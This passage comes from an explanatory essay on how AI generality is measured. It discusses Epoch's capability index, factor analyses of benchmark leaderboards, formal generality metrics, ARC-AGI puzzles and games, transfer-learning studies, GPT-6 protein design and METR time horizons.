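| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs to gain about 35 points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, November 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra. Under the formula, the expected scores for the two models on WeirdML are 91% and 87%. Their expected scores on ARC-AGI, which both have nearly saturated, differ by less than one percentage point.

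Epoch also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another, giving GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance against Claude Fable 5.1 but only 72% against Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities depend on the index's benchmarks and formula, and a different set of benchmarks can reverse a close result. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Opus 5.5 at 59 on its own composite index and GPT-6 Astra at about 57.

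A model's overall score can also hide differences in its ability across fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra a score of 170 when the index uses only mathematics benchmarks and 164 when it uses only software benchmarks. Fable 5.1 scored 167 on the software version. Astra had the highest overall score at the time, but someone choosing a model for programming would have had reason to prefer Fable 5.1.

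We can't use these separate scores to judge whether mathematics has improved faster than programming, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index, according to its *Domain-specific ECI*. The general index also includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber score. An ability can be economically or militarily important and still have almost no effect on the general index.

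### One capability or many?

Ho and colleagues assumed a single dimension and found that it worked fairly well. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) tested this assumption on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, where one organization runs every benchmark in the same way. Zhu focused on four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench (work at a computer's command line), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (using software tools while talking to a customer). If these benchmarks measure something that ordinary tests don't, they deserve separate attention.

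Zhu captured the leaderboard on July 6, 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each a model at one setting for how much it reasons. Of these, 421 had enough scores to include, but the main results come from the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79.

With correlations that high, passing twelve benchmarks provides much less evidence than twelve independent results would. By a standard formula, the average of twelve equally variable scores with a typical correlation of 0.79 varies about as much as the average of 1.2 unrelated scores.

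Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks about an hour before capturing the data:

| Question | Pass mark | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does one factor dominate? | Over 50% of the variation the benchmarks share | 74.5%: passed |
| Does that factor follow release date? | Date accounts for at least 30% of it | 50.5%: passed |
| Does the factor's share drop after adjusting for date? | By at least 15 points | 14.9 points: failed |
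| Do the economic benchmarks form their own factor? | All four load on it by at least 0.40, and more than on other factors | Only one factor found: failed |
| Do several factors predict economic scores better than one average? | Error falls by more than chance would explain, and for most of the four | Passed |

The fourth row shows the structural test, which estimates how many factors the data support. Zhu compared the real scores with random numbers arranged in a table of the same size. Random tables have some accidental pattern, so a factor counts only if it is stronger than nearly all the accidental ones. Zhu measured each factor's strength by its eigenvalue, and the twelve eigenvalues add up to twelve. The first was 9.53, far above the random threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, well below its threshold of 1.57. Only one factor passed, and the same was true after Zhu adjusted the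 scores for release date.

When Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But even this exploratory factor wasn't purely economic, because a difficult set of terminal tasks (0.82) and a test of factual knowledge (0.69) also loaded heavily on it, and Zhu had classed neither as economic.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, once using the average of the eleven scores and once using three factors extracted from them. Zhu estimated the factors and fitted both predictions on some of the models, then measured the errors on the rest, so that the three-factor prediction couldn't be more accurate just because it overfitted the data.

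The average alone explained 77.1% of the variation in economic scores, and the three factors explained 80.8%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

The two tests give different results because a second factor has to be large to pass the structural test, especially with only 96 configurations. A small but consistent improvement in prediction is enough to pass the predictive test. For example, height may explain most of the variation in people's shoe sizes, but knowing a person's sex could still improve a guess slightly.

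The predictive result doesn't show that economic benchmarks measure something special. The same three factors also improved predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the eleven left still included the other three, and Zhu didn't try hiding all four together. The advantage appeared with two kinds of linear regression but reversed with two methods based on decision trees, although the tree-based methods fitted the data worse.

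Part of the improvement could also come from weighting the benchmarks better as measures of a single ability. A plain average gives every benchmark equal weight, even if some are much noisier than others, while three factors let the regression change those weights. A comparison with the best weighted average would help to separate this effect from a real second ability.

The evidence so far favours one dominant dimension plus some smaller ones that are useful for prediction. The number of smaller dimensions researchers find depends partly on their rules for counting. Among the earlier studies that Zhu reviews, one found three factors in 27 tasks and another found eight in 44 benchmarks.

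### Everything improves at once

The dominant dimension could largely reflect when the models were released. Suppose one team at every lab works on vision and a separate team works on arithmetic. Each skill improves by ten points a year, and scores among models released in the same year vary independently on the two skills, with a standard deviation of five points on each. Vision and arithmetic scores are then uncorrelated within any year, but across five years of models their correlation is about 0.89, because the newer models are better at both.

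Zhu addresses this by predicting each benchmark score from the model's release date and analysing what is left over. This tests whether a model that is unusually good at one thing *for its date* is also unusually good at others. The dominant factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, so it remained dominant. The size of the fall is very uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a drop of 33. The fall was 24 points when Zhu kept one configuration per model instead of counting several settings of the same model separately.

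Model size is a related confound. Larger models usually score better on everything, even compared with models released on the same day. An earlier study, which Zhu used as a template, examined a different leaderboard and found that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the correlation remained, but labs also differ in their data, staff and money, and neither adjustment fully removes the effects of those differences.

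Adjusting for date can also remove too much. If labs have been improving general ability, it will rise over time, and the adjustment will discard part of it. Leaderboard data can't separate these possibilities, but an experiment could by measuring transfer directly. Researchers would train copies of one model on different subjects and check whether each copy improves on subjects outside its training.

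Another difficulty with calling the factor intelligence is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in models, so Ernest Davis's warning about exams designed for people applies to correlations as well. Most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy but can do little better than guess on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale with fixed difficulties can fit both groups, because the science questions are harder than the puzzles for most people but easier for those models.

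The general factor among models is therefore probably not the one Spearman found in people, though it can still be useful for comparing models with each other.

### Measuring one system's generality

A common factor describes a group. To find out whether one particular system is general, we need a measure that could apply to it even if no other system existed. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed one in their 2007 paper *Universal Intelligence*:

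intelligence of π = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The system π can be any program that acts and receives rewards. V is its expected total reward in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can simulate the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one with a K of 20 has about a thousandth of the weight of one with a K of 10.

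The denominator of this task count includes every environment a computer can simulate, so nobody can improve a system's score by leaving out the tasks it fails. The weights solve a problem raised by LeCun's argument, that any list of automated tasks is a vanishingly small share of all computable ones. Because the weights shrink quickly as environments become more complex, success in a limited number of simple environments can noticeably raise the total.

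No one can calculate this measure, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program. The length of that program depends on the programming language, so switching languages can change which environments count as simple and which of two systems scores higher. The measure also combines breadth and level in one number, so a moderate score could belong to a system that does fairly well across many environments or to a specialist that excels in heavily weighted ones.

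José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated the two in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric* (2021). They plot a system's success rate p(h) against task difficulty h and calculate:

capability = area under the curve = ∫ p(h) dh

spread = √(2∫ h p(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

A perfectly general system in this sense can do every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it. Its success curve drops straight from 100% to zero at that difficulty, and its spread is zero. Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. An all-rounder does every task up to difficulty 4, half of the tasks from 4 to 6, and nothing harder. A specialist does half of the tasks at every difficulty, because it can do all the tasks that involve words and none that involve pictures.

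| | Tasks done | Capability | Spread | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All-rounder | 50 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Specialist | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The task count is the same, but the all-rounder is five times as general on this measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, other animals and AI systems, and found that high capability and high generality do not always occur together.

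Measured generality depends on how the tester assigns difficulty. If the tester rates every picture task as harder than every word task, the specialist's curve drops vertically from success to failure, and its generality is infinite. Using human difficulty ratings avoids this arbitrary choice, but it penalizes machines when the tasks that are hard for them differ from those that are hard for people. For example, a pocket calculator can easily multiply two twelve-digit numbers, which most people would find hard.

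### Is the ten-area profile a task count?

Hendrycks and colleagues take a more practical approach. Their ten areas come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing correlations among a great many human tests. These are the scores they published, with a maximum of ten in each area:

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
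| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so a newer one would probably score higher in several areas. The scores by area are more informative than the total, which hides the fact that GPT-5 gained at least six points in three areas and none in three others.

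The total is still a kind of task count, because testers add up points for passing tests. It also depends on where they draw the boundaries between areas. If they had divided mathematics into two areas worth ten points each, GPT-5 would have scored 67 out of 110, or 61%. If they had divided memory storage instead, it would have scored 52%.

It is still a much better count than most. The mailbox percentages ranged from 20% to 92% depending on how the manager and the consultant divided the work, but one such change here moves the total by only about five points. The areas come from an existing theory, so nobody chose them to suit a particular model. All the points in a column belong to one model. Each area also has a maximum, so once GPT-5 has earned all ten points in mathematics, it can't make up for its missing memory by solving more problems.

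The total is a sum, so high scores in some areas can still offset a gap in another. Multiplying the ten scores would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it scored zero on memory storage. Adding makes sense if memory storage is just one useful ability among ten, while multiplying makes sense if a system without it can't do most human work. Which is right probably depends on the job, since a translator can translate today's document without remembering yesterday's, but a manager has to remember earlier meetings.

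Another weakness of the theory is that its categories describe how abilities separate among people, and machine abilities may separate differently. When Zhu forced the analysis of the leaderboard data to produce three factors, the factors resembled practical computer work, academic knowledge and hard physics reasoning, which don't match the ten human areas. These factors are too uncertain to replace the human categories, but they are a reason not to assume that ten points in one area represent as much machine ability as ten points in another.

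### How much better is one model than another?

None of these measures shows *how much* more capable one model is than another. Measuring that difference requires an interval scale, on which every one-unit step represents the same amount. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, in the sense that a ten-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. But the distances between models come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes, and another choice would fit the same data. Suppose we replace the index with a scale on which capability doubles every five index points:

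| Model | Epoch's index | Doubling scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 446 |

On Epoch's index, the step from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 is 1.2 times as big as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. On the doubling scale, it is about 29 times as big. Both scales put the models in the same order, and if we adjust the curve to match the new scale, every predicted benchmark score stays the same, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right. The doubling scale is plausible, because when Epoch launched its index, a five-point gain went with roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half the time.

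Item response theory arguably provides a natural unit for measuring success at answering questions. If every question has the same discrimination, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on all of them. But someone who gets 90% on a law exam has nine times the odds of answering correctly as someone who gets 50%, and that doesn't make them nine times as good a lawyer. Epoch's benchmarks also don't have equal discrimination, since a five-point gain multiplies the odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

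The benchmarks also change with the models. Designers build new tests to distinguish between the leading models, often in areas labs are working on, such as mathematics and coding. If the newer tests favour the newest models' strengths, the index can rise faster even when broader ability does not. This is a particular problem for anyone who uses the slope of an index to judge whether AI research is speeding up.

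Rankings are much safer, as long as the gap is large and the benchmarks are relevant. Only a strange set of tests would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet above Fable 5.2, however the scores were rescaled. An index can also predict scores on a named benchmark, and those scores have a definite meaning. But a high place on an index doesn't establish that a model is good enough for a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. Epoch could have used the index to choose which models to try first, but it had to give them the work to find out whether they could do it.

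## Performance on unfamiliar tasks

An index like Epoch's can predict scores on tests similar to those it already includes, but a general AI would also have to handle tasks unlike any of them.

Success on an unfamiliar task is stronger evidence of general ability than another success on a familiar one, because a narrow system would be much less likely to manage it. A game invented last week, for example, is unfamiliar because no model can have practised it.

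Unfamiliarity is a matter of degree. Someone who has solved hundreds of sudokus can solve a new one largely by habit. A task can also be new to a model even though its developers have seen similar tasks and prepared the model for them. The best evidence of progress toward general AI comes from tasks that are unlike those the model was trained on and that its developers did not anticipate.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

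François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this idea in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (what it has since seen of the task) and the difficulty of generalizing from that experience to the test. The full formula measures these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, and nobody can calculate it exactly. Without its weights and averages, each task contributes roughly:

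skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The denominator includes only information relevant to the task, so knowing Roman history does not lower a system's score for solving a maze. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system could not carry over from its practice.

Suppose two systems each solve 80% of a set of new puzzles. System A's developers generated a million similar puzzles and trained it on them, while system B saw only three worked examples. With invented values for the other quantities:

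| System | Skill | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

A benchmark would rank the two systems equally, but B's result is 18 times A's. B is the better bet on a different kind of puzzle.

A slow learner could still be a general AI if it eventually learned most of what people can do, so efficiency and generality are different properties. The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because their experience includes much of the internet and outsiders don't know exactly which parts. The definition is more useful for designing tests, because a designer can choose puzzles that need little prior knowledge and allow little practice, so that differences in score mostly reflect differences in learning.

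### The grid puzzles

Chollet's paper introduced such a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 cells on a side. A rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside.

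People find these puzzles fairly easy, but most people don't solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* cites a study of 1,729 online workers, who averaged 76% on one public set and 64% on another. Ten workers tried each puzzle in the second set, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases, so the workers did much better as a group than the average worker did alone.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, describes their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition with 913 teams scored about 20% using a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5% by further training the system on each puzzle's examples. Language models became far larger over the same years but still did badly on the tests.

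That changed in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%. It cost $27 per puzzle at its cheaper setting, compared with about $5 to pay a person. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argues that giving GPT-4 more computing power could not have produced this result.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in one puzzle, which raised the average human solving time from about 30 seconds to about 300. The released version of o3 scored 3% at its medium setting, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. What o3 had learned about the first set of puzzles hardly helped with harder ones in the same format. But by November 2026, ARC Prize's leaderboard listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first version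 and 95.8% on the second.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains the controls or the goal. A player might press a key, see a block turn, and eventually discover that turning it to match a pattern finishes the level.

The designers tried to make the games different from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also kept most of the games private and gave the private games mechanics that the 25 public ones mostly lack.

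The score depends on how many actions the player needs:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among testers who finished that level. An AI that takes 20 actions where the median person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model can earn only a little extra credit for beating the human figure.

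The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two testers finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten testers finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. Overall, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on these games, so a score of 100% is far above a typical person's.

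AI scores rose from almost zero to the maximum in eight months. The May figure below is from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the two September figures are from its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
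| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen and carries out its moves. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. These additions made so much difference that Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none".

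OpenAI had found the same effect in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its reasoning and a condensed history. Before that, it had to work out the game again on every move, without the plans behind its earlier moves. So the very low scores from the spring were partly due to the harness.

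Some popular comparisons are misleading because the models were run with different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% for this reason. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise in under two months.

The higher figure better reflects what Astra can do, because users normally let the model keep its reasoning, and neither feature includes advice about the games. Chollet accepts that companies will use different settings "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

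Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that private set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each success. At the 42% success rate on the public games, that is about $35 per solved game, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. But Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it learned each game from less experience than people needed.

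### Better abstraction or better preparation?

A rising score could mean that models have become better at working out new rules, or that developers have prepared them better for this type of test.

There is good evidence that models were prepared for the first two versions. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, its reasoning referred to the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's colour codes, and the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. Gemini had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC material. The foundation kept the test puzzles secret, so this doesn't mean the model had been trained on the answers. But a developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened, perhaps unintentionally.

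The leaderboard also gives some support to this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, have similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9% and 81.7%, but they score 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to handle new problems, we would expect the two models to be closer on ARC-AGI-3. However, ARC-AGI-3 also requires exploration and memory, and ARC Prize now publishes results from more than one harness, so preparation may explain only part of the gap.

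People can also prepare a system through its harness. Researchers at Duke University developed a harness using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a fourth game, but the model stayed at 0% on a fifth. By the end of July, a purpose-built system called Tycho had reached 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Neither result shows much about how the underlying model would do on games the developers hadn't seen.

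Preparation is a less convincing explanation for Astra's score on the private games. Even a model that has practised on many grid games has to discover the rules of a new one. Astra did so in fewer actions than people, which a system trying moves at random could not do. In its notes, it used a compact notation that it had made up during play for the objects, the controls and its plans. There is also some evidence from outside the test. OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial card game released after the model's training data ended. The game was not wholly unfamiliar, though, because it had a predecessor.

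The two explanations are compatible. Practice on many invented games could teach a model how to explore, and exploring is a general skill if the model can use it elsewhere. Testers could check whether Astra can do so by giving it unfamiliar accounting software with no manual, or a laboratory instrument with mislabelled controls.

Scores from before developers have had time to respond to a test are also worth recording. On ARC-AGI-3, every leading model initially scored below 1%. By the time Astra took the test, developers had known the format for months. ARC Prize also announced before the launch that its foundation's sponsors include five leading AI labs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and they recommend tests that add new questions every month or generate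 them as the model takes the test. New questions would prevent memorization, but testers would also have to change the format to limit preparation.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but does not claim that it is AGI. Unlike many human tasks, all the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Most published transfer experiments use smaller open models, because outsiders can't control the training of a commercial one.

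Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained copies of a model on two tasks and changed the rules for the test. In a card game where the player combines four cards to make 24, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task, finding the way through city streets, used compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions, and others by reinforcement learning, which means trying solutions and receiving a reward for correct ones.

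| Success under the new rule | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Street navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Training by imitation made the models much worse under the new rule, apparently because they had learned the old rule too rigidly. Reinforcement learning helped, but only by 3.5 points in the card game, and making 24 with a different value for the king differs very little from the original task.

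Other studies tested whether gains transfer to less similar tasks. This matters more for general AI because companies now train their models heavily on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 open models trained to reason. In most of those that did well at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other areas. The researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other areas, while those trained to imitate solutions often lost general abilities.

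Two more studies from 2025 found limits to how well gains from reinforcement learning transfer to other tasks. For *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues collected 92,000 problems in six areas. Models improved easily at mathematics, code and science when trained on other areas, but to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, they needed training in those areas. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues compared open models with and without reinforcement learning, and also trained models on one area at a time. They found large gains on tasks similar to the training but inconsistent gains elsewhere, which could vanish when a task needed a different pattern of reasoning.

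Cheng and colleagues point out that mathematics, code and science are common in models' pretraining text, so reinforcement learning on one of them may partly bring out abilities the model already had in the others. This fits the view in the foundation's 2026 paper that models reason well only in areas where they have enough knowledge and where training could provide exact feedback.

Training on mathematics and code can improve other abilities, but we can't assume that it improves all of them. A model that has gone from school algebra to open problems in mathematics may have improved a lot at physics and very little at negotiating. These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and larger models may transfer more. Without similar experiments on the largest models, we can't tell how much of their breadth comes from transfer and how much from training on more subjects.

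### From Deep Blue to Gato

The history of game-playing programs shows why it matters whether a method or a system transfers. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits techniques developed for ARC-AGI with later success in mathematics competitions, but it was researchers who applied those techniques to mathematics.

Much of Deep Blue was specific to chess, including its special-purpose chips. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and improved by playing against itself. MuZero (2019) used one algorithm for the same three games and 57 Atari video games. This was real progress toward a more general method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each board game, and the network trained on chess could not play Go.

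DeepMind's Gato (2022) was a single network that did 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them, but it had trained on examples of those same tasks. DeepMind then gave it a little training on tasks left out of the original training. The earlier training helped with some of these, but not with the Atari game *Boxing*, where a network trained from scratch did better.

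### Designing proteins

Puzzles and games are convenient tests, but a model could be good at them and little else. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes a more practical case. Specialized biology models usually design proteins, but a general-purpose model did part of this work by reasoning and writing ordinary code.

The task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, which can be a first step toward a drug. It had three stages:

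1. Design a three-dimensional shape that should fit the target. GPT-6.2 did this.
2. Find a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that will fold into the shape. Specialized models supplied these sequences.
3. Choose the most promising candidates for the laboratory. Specialized models did this too.

The protein company Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound their targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, lists the five targets, which are all human proteins. Of the 35 successful designs, 18 bound a single target, IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

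凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) contrasts the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. The comparison is rough because the two studies shared only three targets and may have used different laboratory methods. On a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a given feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, while an unreleased OpenAI model scored well above it, at 43.7% to 27.8%.

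In a second experiment, OpenAI's models wrote the amino acid sequences themselves. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound the target. This task was easier because the models started from proteins whose overall structure was already suitable.

It is unclear how much GPT-6.2 contributed to the first result, because a good sequence designer and a strict filter might get some successes out of mediocre shapes. OpenAI could check by running shapes from RFdiffusion and from a much simpler program through the same specialized tools, for the same five targets. If the simple program's shapes did nearly as well as GPT-6.2's, the specialized tools would deserve most of the credit.

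This protein design case adds at most one entry to a task count, and none if the count requires a system to do the whole job alone. It is better evidence of generality than its effect on the count suggests, because the same family of models also writes software and plays unfamiliar games, which are very different tasks from protein design. It is also hard to get a good laboratory result by memorizing answers, since the test is whether a new protein binds.

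But the task may have been more familiar than it looks. Specialized programs had already designed binders for all five targets, and scientists had published papers about them. GPT-6.2 could have learned from those papers which parts of each target to aim at and which shapes tend to work. OpenAI also acknowledges that memorization may have affected some of its computer-scored tests. OpenAI does not publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 worked out how to design proteins from general knowledge of chemistry and geometry or had practised on thousands of design problems. Chollet's measure divides skill by experience, so they can't apply it without knowing how much practice the model had.

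A tougher test would use a target whose structure was first published after the model's training ended, and for which nobody had designed a binder. OpenAI could go further and train two copies of a smaller model, one without any protein design data, to see how much of the ability remained. The answer is important for predicting how the model will do in a field its developers have not yet worked on, though it makes little difference to a biologist who needs a protein that binds.

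## Long tasks and whole jobs

A model that proposes a good shape for a protein has done one stage of developing a drug. Somebody also has to choose the target, order the tests, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to try next. Most jobs are like this. A system could be good at every part of a job when people hand it the parts one at a time, and still be unable to do the whole job.

### When every step has to work

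Suppose a model has to organize a small conference, which takes 20 steps, such as booking the venue, inviting the speakers and ordering lunch. It does each step correctly 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the event. If the mistakes are independent, the conference succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even though a task count would include all 20 steps as automated.

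A human organizer makes mistakes too, but will probably notice that the venue's confirmation has the wrong date, and will call to change it. Suppose the model notices a share d of its mistakes and redoes the step each time, again with a 95% chance of getting it right. It either succeeds at once, or makes a mistake, notices it and is back where it started. So its chance s of eventually getting the step right satisfies s = 0.95 + 0.05d × s, which gives:

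s = 0.95 ÷ (1 − 0.05d)

| Mistakes noticed and fixed | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| Half | 59% | 7% |
| 80% | 81% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 77% |

Suppose another model gets each step right 99% of the time but never notices a mistake. On a benchmark of single steps, it would score 99%, well ahead of the 95% for the model that notices 80% of its mistakes. At organizing the conference, the two are almost equal, at 82% and 81%. Noticing and correcting errors is part of agency, and testers can only measure it by giving a model work long enough for uncorrected errors to matter.

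Real work can turn out worse or better than this arithmetic suggests. Some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending 300 people an invitation with the wrong date, and a model that checks its own work may miss an error for the same reason it made it. But mistakes often share a cause. If the model misunderstands the instructions for 5% of conferences, gets every step of those wrong and makes no other mistakes, it still gets 95% of single steps right, but it also gets 95% of whole conferences right. So we can't calculate how well a model will do a job from how well it does the parts.

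### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, created the best-known measure of how well AI handles long tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, describe the method:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The first version had 170, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest was a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script. One of the longer ones, at eight hours, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster.
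2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded.
3. Have AI models attempt the same tasks without help, and score the results automatically.
4. For each model, fit a curve that relates its success to the logarithm of the human time.
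5. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

The method resembles item response theory, with human time used in place of an estimated difficulty. The curve is:

log odds of success = β × (log h − log t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon does not measure how long the model takes.

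METR (2026) gives the formula for reading off a horizon at any other success rate p, which is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were about a fifth as long as those at 50%, which implies that β is about 0.86. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the curve then gives:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 17 seconds | 99% |
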